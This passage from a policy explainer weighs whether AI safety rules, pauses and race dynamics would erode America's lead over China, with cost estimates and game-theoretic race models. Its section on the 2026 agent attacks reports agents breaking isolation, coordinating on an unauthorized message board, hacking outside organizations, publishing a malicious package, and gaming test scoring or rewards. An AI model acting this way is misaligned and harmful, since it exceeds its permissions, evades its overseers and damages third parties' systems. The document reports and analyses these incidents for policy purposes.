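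A short lead can also help with defense, even if it isn't decisive. Anthropic says that Firefox's developers, who had early access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Weaker systems were already a danger to careless companies by July, when Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. 80,000 Hours expects the abilities of the most dangerous American models to reach China about six months later, so companies with early access have roughly that long to repair their software, while companies without it may not learn of their flaws until they are attacked.

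## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

A lead of six or seven months could survive some safety rules but not others. Politicians who warn that regulation will let China take the lead rarely say which kind they mean. Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed everything from publishing a document to stopping training altogether, and these measures would slow American developers by very different amounts.

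### What each kind of rule costs

The best official estimate of the work a safety rule would require is for reporting. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out Biden's executive order. Companies planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have to notify the department every quarter and then answer its questions about security and test results within 30 days. In its notice in the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that this would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, and it expected at most 15 companies to have to report. If all 15 did, that would be about 333 hours each, or a sixth of one employee's working year.

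SIIA (2024), a trade association for software companies, replied that in its members' experience such reports take much longer. But even if they took ten times as long as the official figure, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees to prepare them, and its researchers could keep working while the department read the reports. Trump revoked Biden's order four months later, which removed the basis for the rule.

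Incident reports should cost developers less than quarterly ones, because developers file them only when something goes wrong. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Legislature. Investigating an incident takes much more work than reporting it, but a company whose model had broken into someone's computers would presumably investigate even if no rule required a report.

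SB 53 also makes large developers publish a safety policy. According to a California State Senate press release, the bill's author presented this as writing into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised. If so, the rule adds little cost for a company that keeps its promises. California never estimated that cost. The state's Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) counted only government spending, including about $2 million a year for eight staff at the California Justice Department. The version it examined also required yearly outside audits from 2030, and the committee didn't estimate what those would cost developers either.

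The cost of requiring approval before release is even harder to estimate. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required tests before developers could train or release the largest models. *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), an Encina Advisors study on the opponents' side, predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave the state, but it gave no compliance cost for any developer. Most of its figures describe the industry's size and tax payments, and its account of the legal uncertainty relies on Andreessen Horowitz, which was campaigning against the bill. Encina Advisors also thought that companies might move to other states, which would hurt California but keep those companies in the United States.

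The state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the same bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because they covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. That threshold is better evidence that the bill would spare small companies than that it wouldn't delay the leading ones.

| Kind of rule | Best available estimate | Likely effect on the lead |
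|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy | No official figure for developers; about 1 percent of training costs together with testing and incident reports, according to Astral Codex Ten | A few days |
| Reporting to the government | About 333 hours per company a year, according to the Commerce Department; SIIA thinks this too low | Close to none |
| Outside audits | No official figure; perhaps 1 percent of training costs together with chip location checks, a guess by Astral Codex Ten | A few days |
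| Approval before release | No official figure | Up to the length of the review, and more if development has to wait for it |
| Pause in training | No official figure | Up to the length of the pause, if China doesn't slow down |

### A tenfold advantage against a 2 percent cost

The two 1 percent figures come from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the Astral Codex Ten essay that equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. (The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) carried it on 2 December 2025.) His calculation runs as follows:

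1. America has ten times as much compute as China, so it can train a model ten times as big.
2. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. A company might pay $25 million to do the same work itself.
3. Training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth at most.
4. People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would be in staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent.
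5. The next set of demands, for outside audits and chips whose location governments can check, might add another 1 percent.
6. America could then train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best.

The last step is easier to judge in days. If developers' compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and safety rules raise the cost of training by a share *x*, a fixed budget buys less compute, and the lead shrinks by

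log(1 + *x*) / log *g* years.

This formula doesn't include China's compute. Under the same rules, America would lose the same number of days whether it had ten times China's compute or only twice as much, though the loss would matter more in the second case.

| Added cost of training | Lead lost if compute grows threefold a year | Lead lost if compute grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 7 days | 3 days |
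| 10 percent | 1 month | 2 weeks |
| 20 percent | 2 months | 1 month |
| 100 percent | 7½ months | 3½ months |

By Alexander's figures, safety rules would shorten the United States' lead by about a week at most. He overestimated that lead, because Chinese models turned out to be six or seven months behind in tests rather than one or two years. But a week would still be a small part of a six-month lead.

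His estimate of GPT-6's training cost matters more. It was a forecast, and a high one given that Microsoft's capital spending on AI in all of 2025 was about $80 billion, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. If a training run costs $1 billion, the same $25 million of tests is 2.5 percent of that. Alexander's tenfold allowance for staff and delay raises the share to 25 percent, enough to lose between one and two and a half months. The allowance is a guess from people he doesn't name, and it would probably be smaller for a company that already runs such tests.

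A figure that OpenAI published in August 2026 also suggests that 2 percent may be too low. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company required automated systems to watch its most capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity it covers. Much of a model's training needs no such monitoring, so the overhead for the whole model is lower. If half of the total compute needed it, for example, the overhead would be 10 percent, or two weeks to a month of lead.

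OpenAI added this monitoring voluntarily because it could no longer trust its existing safeguards, so a law requiring it would cost the company nothing extra. But the figure suggests that the cost of controlling a model rises as models become more dangerous. Alexander estimated the cost of the 2025 bills, which mostly required testing and disclosure, and a law written for the models of 2027 might require much more.

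Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten and that lawmakers pass ten such rules. Training would then cost twice as much and, going by the table, the United States could lose its whole lead. He answers that chip exports would matter even more. He cites a projection that letting Nvidia sell China one type of advanced chip, a proposal then under discussion, would cut America's compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. By the same formula, a fall from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by 8 to 18 months. This is a good reply to people who oppose safety rules and support chip sales, but it doesn't answer people who oppose both.

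The calculation is weakest on delay. An engineer who waits two weeks for a lawyer's approval costs the company only two weeks' salary, but her project is still two weeks late. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a direct reply to Alexander, argues that compliance slows everyone who has to deal with it. Its example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees work in the legal department. They are 2.5 percent of the staff, but the reply claims that they slow the company's work by far more than that. It doesn't measure the slowdown, and it concedes that Facebook presumably thinks the lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

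The reply also warns that rules tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008, and that ambitious young researchers may avoid companies with a lot of compliance work. The recruitment worry seems weaker, since Anthropic has long advertised its caution and still makes some of the best models. But the reply is right about delay. A 2 percent cost takes three to seven days off the lead, so a single two-week wait for a signature would shorten it by more than everything in Alexander's budget, if research stopped during the wait.

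Alexander's estimate also excludes rules on how people use AI. He thinks Colorado's 2024 law, which requires yearly discrimination assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses, could do much more harm than a safety rule because it burdens customers, and America needs them to adopt AI. If adoption decides the race, as he suspects Beijing believes, a rule that costs little to follow could still do more harm than an expensive rule for five developers, because it would apply to millions of users.

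Some rules might even lengthen the lead. A law that made developers guard their models better would make it harder for China to steal them, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Navigating AI Risks gives an example of a rule that encouraged innovation. In 1974 Congress limited how much credit card holders could lose to fraud. The payment networks then had to bear the losses, so they developed one of the first commercial applications of neural networks to detect fraud. Abiri cites a review of research on environmental rules that found mostly small effects on competitiveness. These cases show that a rule's benefits can make up for its burdens, but neither industry was trying to protect a six-month lead, and a benefit that took ten years to arrive would come too late.

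### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their own training after their models had attacked other organizations' computers. These pauses partly show what developers lose when training is delayed. Most of the training they stopped was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Developers build thousands of these tasks, which they call environments.

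| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; a few still on hold on 31 August |
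| OpenAI | Training, tests and tool use of its most capable models | From late September, with no end date announced at the time |

None of the summer pauses was a general halt. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). News reports sometimes made the pauses sound larger than they were. Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says only that the company paused the riskier environments. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on that post, notes that neither company came close to the kind of stop PauseAI asks for, though it calls the reinforcement learning pause plausibly expensive.

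Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI had also slowed work on Astra because it was worried about the model's skill at cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the safeguards good enough for release. Those 25 days are the closest thing to a measurement of how long approval before release would delay a model, although OpenAI was approving its own. The measurement is imperfect because nobody outside the company knows when Astra would otherwise have been ready. An outside agency might also take longer, particularly with its first few models.

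The halt in late September was much broader. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training its latest models only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards. That condition could delay training by days or months.

Nobody seems to have measured what any of this did to the American lead. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Anthropic didn't report an effect on its schedule. Estimates put the lead at about six months in July and six to seven in November, so it didn't obviously shrink. But the estimates compare different models by different methods, and they aren't precise enough to detect a loss of two weeks.

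A pause at one company would probably shorten the American lead by less than the length of the pause, because the lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it. If OpenAI stops for two weeks while Google continues, the country loses at most OpenAI's advantage over Google. A law would slow all the companies together, so a two-week pause required by law would reduce the lead more than a voluntary one at a single company.

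Some of the time also went into repairs that the companies needed anyway. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of its training environments for faults, including broken tasks and tasks that models could pass by cheating. Training on such tasks wastes compute and teaches models bad habits. In February, the company had thrown away three days of training on one model after it learned to game its rewards. Finding the faults earlier might have prevented that loss. The security work was more of a sacrifice, since Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and temporarily stopped developing most new features.

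The pauses also show that some delays are possible despite competitive pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. But both companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and they could protect the work that mattered most to them. A regulator would know less than the companies about which runs could wait.

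### If the follower slows down too

So far, every estimate has assumed that China keeps its pace while America slows. Chinese developers learn from American models, so a delay in America might delay them as well. They have several ways to learn:

- They can distill a model, which requires access to it. A model that its developer hasn't released is mostly out of reach.
- They can read what American researchers publish, or simply see from a new product that an approach works.
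- They can steal it. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Beijing appears to treat hacking as one tool among many for acquiring American technology. A thief can take a model that its developer is still testing.

Let *L* be the lead in months, *d* the American delay, and *k* the share of the delay that passes on to China. The new lead is

*L* − (1 − *k*) × *d*.

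Suppose the United States leads by six months, a safety rule delays American developers by one month, and half of that delay passes on to China. China then arrives half a month later than it otherwise would have, and the lead falls to 5.5 months. If none of the delay passed on, the lead would fall to five months, and if all of it did, the lead would stay at six. With half passed on, a rule would have to delay American developers by a year to use up the lead.

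The value of *k* is unknown, and one half is only a convenient guess. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave Congress reasons to think *k* is low when he testified in April 2026. He said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. He added that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations of their own and that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. Attending a conference isn't the same as building a frontier model, but he is surely right that Chinese developers would keep making progress if American developers stopped.

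The share probably also changes over time. When American developers stop, Chinese developers still have months of released models to copy, so a short delay might hardly slow them. A longer delay would slow them most as they caught up with the Americans.

The effect of an American rule on the country's lead also depends on whether it delays release or training. If a company waits a month for approval to release a model but keeps improving its next one, Chinese developers get access to the finished model a month later, and America's lead in unreleased models may not shrink at all. A pause in training offers no such advantage. This is a fairly strong reason to prefer tests before release to a halt in research, as long as the company can keep the unreleased model from being stolen.

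Someone who wants to cut China off could argue that the United States should instead stop the copying and keep going at full speed. That would help if it worked, but one speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* thinks the United States probably can't stop illicit distillation entirely, and recommends denying China the computing power it needs to use what it copies.

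The follower argument also weakens the case for speed. If half of an American delay passes on to China, half of an American gain may too. A company that skips a month of tests would then lengthen the lead by about two weeks, and China would get the same dangerous abilities two weeks sooner. For this reason, The Conversation concludes that rules that slow American AI could improve American security. That holds if the country uses the time to fix its defenses, since a smaller lead also has drawbacks.

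### China's own rules

Chinese developers have worked under binding AI rules for longer than American developers have. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on deepfakes in January 2023, generative AI services in August 2023, and labels for AI-made content in September 2025. A company must pass a security assessment before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Requiring approval before release is one of the more expensive kinds of rule being considered in the United States.

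China's developers have caught up a good deal under these rules. In 2023 Navigating AI Risks called the best Chinese alternative to ChatGPT "simply subpar" and quoted the journalist Ezra Klein, who thought China seemed willing to "cripple the development of general A.I." to keep control of it. Chinese models are now six or seven months behind American ones, so the rules have not had that effect.

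China's own rules may still have slowed its developers somewhat. Nobody seems to have measured how much, and the effect would be hard to separate from the other things holding them back. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Brookings reports that America's four largest cloud and internet companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Given that gap and a shortage of chips, a few weeks of paperwork would make little noticeable difference. Distillation, by contrast, could let Chinese developers keep pace even if their own rules delayed them a lot.

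Beijing has accepted heavy losses for the sake of control before. Its 2021 campaign against big technology companies cut their market value by about $1 trillion, according to Navigating AI Risks. That campaign wasn't mainly about AI, but it suggests that China's leaders would let some rules slow their companies down.

The Chinese rules are only a rough guide to how much American ones would slow developers down. The 2023 measures exempt developers that don't offer their systems to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and test a model without waiting for approval. The assessment also mostly covers what a chatbot says. Teaching a model to avoid forbidden political topics is probably quicker than finding out whether it can attack a power grid. China's regulator publishes lists of the services it has cleared, so researchers could measure how long approval takes if developers also disclosed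 when they had applied.

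## Whether racing makes a catastrophe more likely

Supporters of joint limits think racing is the main danger in AI, while advocates of speed think the danger is small or worth accepting. Researchers have tried to settle the question with simple mathematical models since at least 2013. Events in 2026 also show how companies behave under competition.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that later researchers often revisit. In its simplest form, two teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability plus (1 − *s*), and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

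A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead in capability by *D*, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower has two options:

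1. It can let the leader win. The leader's system is safe with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
2. It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins and expects almost *s* − *D*.

The follower holds back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so it chooses a safety level *s* equal to its lead *D* divided by enmity *e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least *e*. If its lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.4 instead, it chooses 0.5, and the chance falls to 50 percent.

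| Leader's safety level | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.8 | *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| *D* = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| *D* = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the model, doubling the lead increases safety as much as halving the enmity does, until safety reaches its maximum. The model therefore supports part of the case for export controls, which aim to lengthen the lead, and part of the case for diplomacy, which might reduce enmity. But a policy can improve one while worsening the other. If chip controls raised the lead *D* from 0.2 to 0.3 and the resentment they caused raised the enmity *e* from 0.4 to 0.6, safety would stay at 0.5.

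Only the follower's enmity matters here, because the follower decides whether to overtake. If China is behind, the leader's safety depends on how much Beijing would mind an American victory, and American promises of global dominance probably make it mind more.

Armstrong and his coauthors don't consider a law that binds only the leader, but their assumptions imply that such a law could make the leader lose the race, and that a mild version could raise the risk of disaster while a strict one lowers it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 if there were no law. If the law requires 0.6, the follower overtakes with a safety level just under 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent. If the law requires 0.9, the follower still overtakes, but it can do so with a safety level of almost 0.7, so the chance of disaster falls to about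 30 percent. Schumer's two aims conflict in both cases, though they needn't if the lead is long enough.

### Information and the number of teams

The paper's most surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know more. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution. With enmity at its maximum, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

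| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only their own | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's | 42 percent | 67 percent |

A team has a strong reason to cut corners on safety if it knows its rival is close behind. If it doesn't know where it stands in the race, it can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins, and it might take on extra risk in a race it would have won anyway.

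More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. The usual case is awkward for American policy because several American companies are near the frontier. Merging some of them would reduce the number of racers but give the remaining companies more market power.

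### Models that change the conclusions

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives Washington and Beijing a reason to compare their AI models, whereas the information result, taken literally, is a reason not to. In the paper's model, two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger begins when the most capable system gets ahead of safety research. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

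The models differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. They can use information to decide how far to cut their precautions, but not to respond to a rival who breaks a promise. Real companies can change their plans, so the newer model's assumption seems more realistic, and it makes outside evaluators look more useful.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that a race isn't inevitable. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high levels racing stops being stable even if no government forbids it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 6 percent a year if they raced and 3 percent if they advanced only as fast as safety did. Restraint is better for both if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 3 percent, though each may still race if it expects the other to. The firms in the model count only their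 own lost profits, so they would accept more risk than the public should.

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than an enemy's victory at maximum enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, lets it be much worse. Two countries each choose between pausing and racing, and a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. *C* is the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

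The formulas give two thresholds for *C* when the countries are evenly matched, the race is winner-takes-all, and there is fairly little uncertainty about who will win. If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does. In between, each pauses only if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt.

A lead makes a mutual pause harder to agree on. If one country would win 73 percent of races in which both made the same choice, it would join a mutual pause once *C* reached about 0.4, but its rival wouldn't until *C* reached about 2.8. With *C* at 2, two equally matched countries could agree to pause, but these two couldn't, because the follower would have too much to gain from a sprint. This counts against the hope that China will negotiate more readily when it is further behind.

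However, an agreement may be easier to keep when one country is ahead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause by the United States and China and finds that similar capabilities leave less time to respond to a secret advance. An American lead could therefore make a pause safer for America to observe but less attractive for China to sign. The paper also warns that domestic rules on the pace of AI development can raise global risk if they let the follower catch up when systems are already very powerful.

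Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly polls, open letters and government actions from 2023 and 2024. Since then, Trump has revoked Biden's executive order on AI and called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

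### Races between companies

Several newer papers model companies instead of countries. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This is a plausible explanation for why some executives warn about AI while building it.

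More resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but they don't always make it more dangerous. With few competitors, a richer firm may spend enough of the extra money on safety to reduce the risk. So restricting computing power could lower or raise the risk, depending on the market.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of competition. His model covers the period between AI that automates programming for AI research and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to making models more capable would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4 percent.

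Those figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real danger. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that companies would choose the assumed pace. Gan's model is more useful for comparing policies. In it, making every company use a quarter of its computing power for safety would leave the risk at 54 percent, because the companies would still race. The White House Accord doesn't slow them in the model either, since it sets no limit on speed.

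One company's restraint does less to prevent a catastrophe than a rule that applies to every company. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that rivals slow down when a company convincingly commits to caution, while Gan finds that they slow only part of the way. In both models, a company has some reason to make such a commitment, and more reason to want a law that binds everyone.

Competition doesn't always speed companies up. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that it can cause premature releases, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. Gan finds that companies would slow down if they all published their findings at once, because none could get ahead. But he notes that real companies keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

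### A race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analyzed the choices of 338 participants who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

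The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. Attitudes to risk didn't predict behavior either. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were much more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of doing so were more than 80 percent higher.

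The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being behind was associated with more unsafe choices after both players had chosen safely, but the association was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest versions and not significant in the other. Reckless players also endangered only themselves. The experiment gives some reason to think that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, but it can't show that governments or AI companies would behave the same way.

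### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that precautions only disadvantage the developer that takes them. In practice some precautions help the developer, as Anthropic found when it removed faulty training tasks that wasted computing power. The 2013 model also ignores the possibility that more time could make AI safer. Later models include this effect. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, a longer period of safety research raises the chance that AGI is aligned.

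*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that the follower's capability doesn't depend on the leader's. But Chinese developers learn from American models, so if American developers slow down, Chinese developers may slow down too, which would make the penalty for caution smaller than the formula *D*/*e* gives.

The models also tend to describe either companies or countries, but an American company has rivals in both California and China, and it answers to politicians who face elections. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a government's short-term interests may conflict with the country's long-term ones. They also assume that the race stops when one side builds superintelligence, although the loser might continue and have its own accident.

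### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

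This is close to what the leader does in the 2013 model, where a short lead allows only a little safety. It is also unusually direct evidence, because a company known for caution made its restraint depend on its competitive position. Bueno de Mesquita's model also suggests that a firm's commitment slows its rivals only if they believe it, and they have less reason to slow down for a company that will keep going whenever they are close.

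Anthropic's most important competitors were probably American. Chinese models were roughly half a year behind in 2026, so if Anthropic had paused for a few weeks, OpenAI or Google could have passed it long before a Chinese company could. In a longer pause, Chinese competition would have mattered too.

Although Anthropic had weakened its promise, it and OpenAI both paused some of their riskier training later that year. Competition evidently made Anthropic unwilling to guarantee a pause, but it didn't prevent every pause.

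### The agent attacks of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their skill at cyberattacks. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked.

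Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests going back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the company had misconfigured the tests. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Human error explains part of this. Somebody set up Anthropic's tests wrongly, and OpenAI's isolation failed. But a configuration mistake only gives a model the opportunity to attack, and doesn't explain why the model does so. Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. That fault comes from how developers train models, and it could appear even in a country with only one AI company.

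Competition among American companies may have made both problems worse by leaving less time to check the tests and study the models. Showing this would require evidence such as a security review that managers cut short to meet a release date, or a warning they ignored because a rival was about to launch. Nobody seems to have produced such evidence. Competition could explain why two companies had similar failures within months of each other, but they may simply have been training similar systems by similar methods.

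There is even less reason to blame competition with China directly. The agents were taking part in tests, and no Chinese deadline is known to have shaped them. The influence of that competition is easier to see in government. Lawfare quotes Hegseth as accepting "imperfect alignment" in the armed forces because military AI would be a race and so "speed wins".

### The triple risk and the healthy lead

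In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that a race to superintelligence would bring three dangers: America might lose, the race might cause a war, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether.

The danger of losing is a weak objection to racing by itself, since a country that refuses to race can lose too. The objection is stronger if calling AI development a race helps start one, which the authors think is possible.

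On war, they worry that governments would hand nuclear decisions to AI to save time, or attack a rival that seemed close to a decisive advantage. They acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is almost built, and that both countries have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

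People who think racing makes a catastrophe more likely worry mainly about losing control of AI. Racing would leave less time for alignment research and take money and staff away from it. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. And the least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If each of five developers independently had a 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them would make that mistake.

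The best reply comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because America could use part of it to work on alignment when the danger was greatest. According to Amadori and colleagues, he also thought that once an American victory was certain, Washington could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

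The 2013 model supports the first half of this reply, since a leader with a longer lead can take more precautions without being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues answer that the plan works only if China doesn't attack first and America can either intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. Washington must also want to use its lead for safety, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment.

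Aschenbrenner's plan has another difficulty. He wrote that a lead of mere months could be decisive, but this argument for seeking a lead also discourages using it for safety. A president who believed him might refuse even a four-week delay for testing. In the model, the leader automatically uses its whole lead for safety because it knows exactly how far ahead it is and when its rival would overtake it. A real government knows neither, and a frightened one might use none of its lead for safety.

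Rendall and colleagues also propose that a country could share what it learns about alignment, even with a rival, whether or not it wins the race. The United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But some alignment techniques might make a rival's models more useful, so Washington would have to choose what to share.

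## Whether the race argument has stopped American AI laws

A government that fears losing a race may refuse even a short delay for safety, and critics of the race framing say American politicians already do. Arbel and Tokson write that the race with China is "at the center of the administration's deregulatory turn". Abiri writes that the belief that safety rules should be given up to win has become "a dominant policy paradigm".

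Most of their evidence is about what people said, which can't show why a bill failed. So it helps to look at particular bills, who decided whether they became law, and the reasons those people gave. Most of the bills come from the states, because Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. An earlier version would have barred a company from releasing a model if an "unreasonable risk" remained that someone would use a hazardous capability, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The bill also required companies to be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles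 Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Opponents brought up China early. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" to add burdens. The firm also put its warning about a Chinese lead on a website, with a form letter that voters could send to their representatives. An open letter from AI entrepreneurs and researchers made nearly the same claim, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in the Taipei Times. She replied that China was advancing rapidly despite its own heavy-handed rules.

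But the letter then lists seven main objections to the bill, and none of them is about China. For instance, the firm argued that the computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold would soon catch startups. It pointed out that export limits on "supercomputers" from the 1990s would cover today's smartphones. It also thought the bill violated the Constitution by interfering with trade between states. The passage on California's economy mentions China again, as one of the places where developers might go. That is hard to believe, because a startup that wanted to avoid California's rules would more likely move to Texas, which would not help China.

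OpenAI used the race to argue for federal rather than state regulation. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China". Taken at its word, the company was arguing for federal rules that bind frontier developers, and it had endorsed a Senate bill to give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing. The argument was also convenient, because California was close to passing a law and Congress wasn't.

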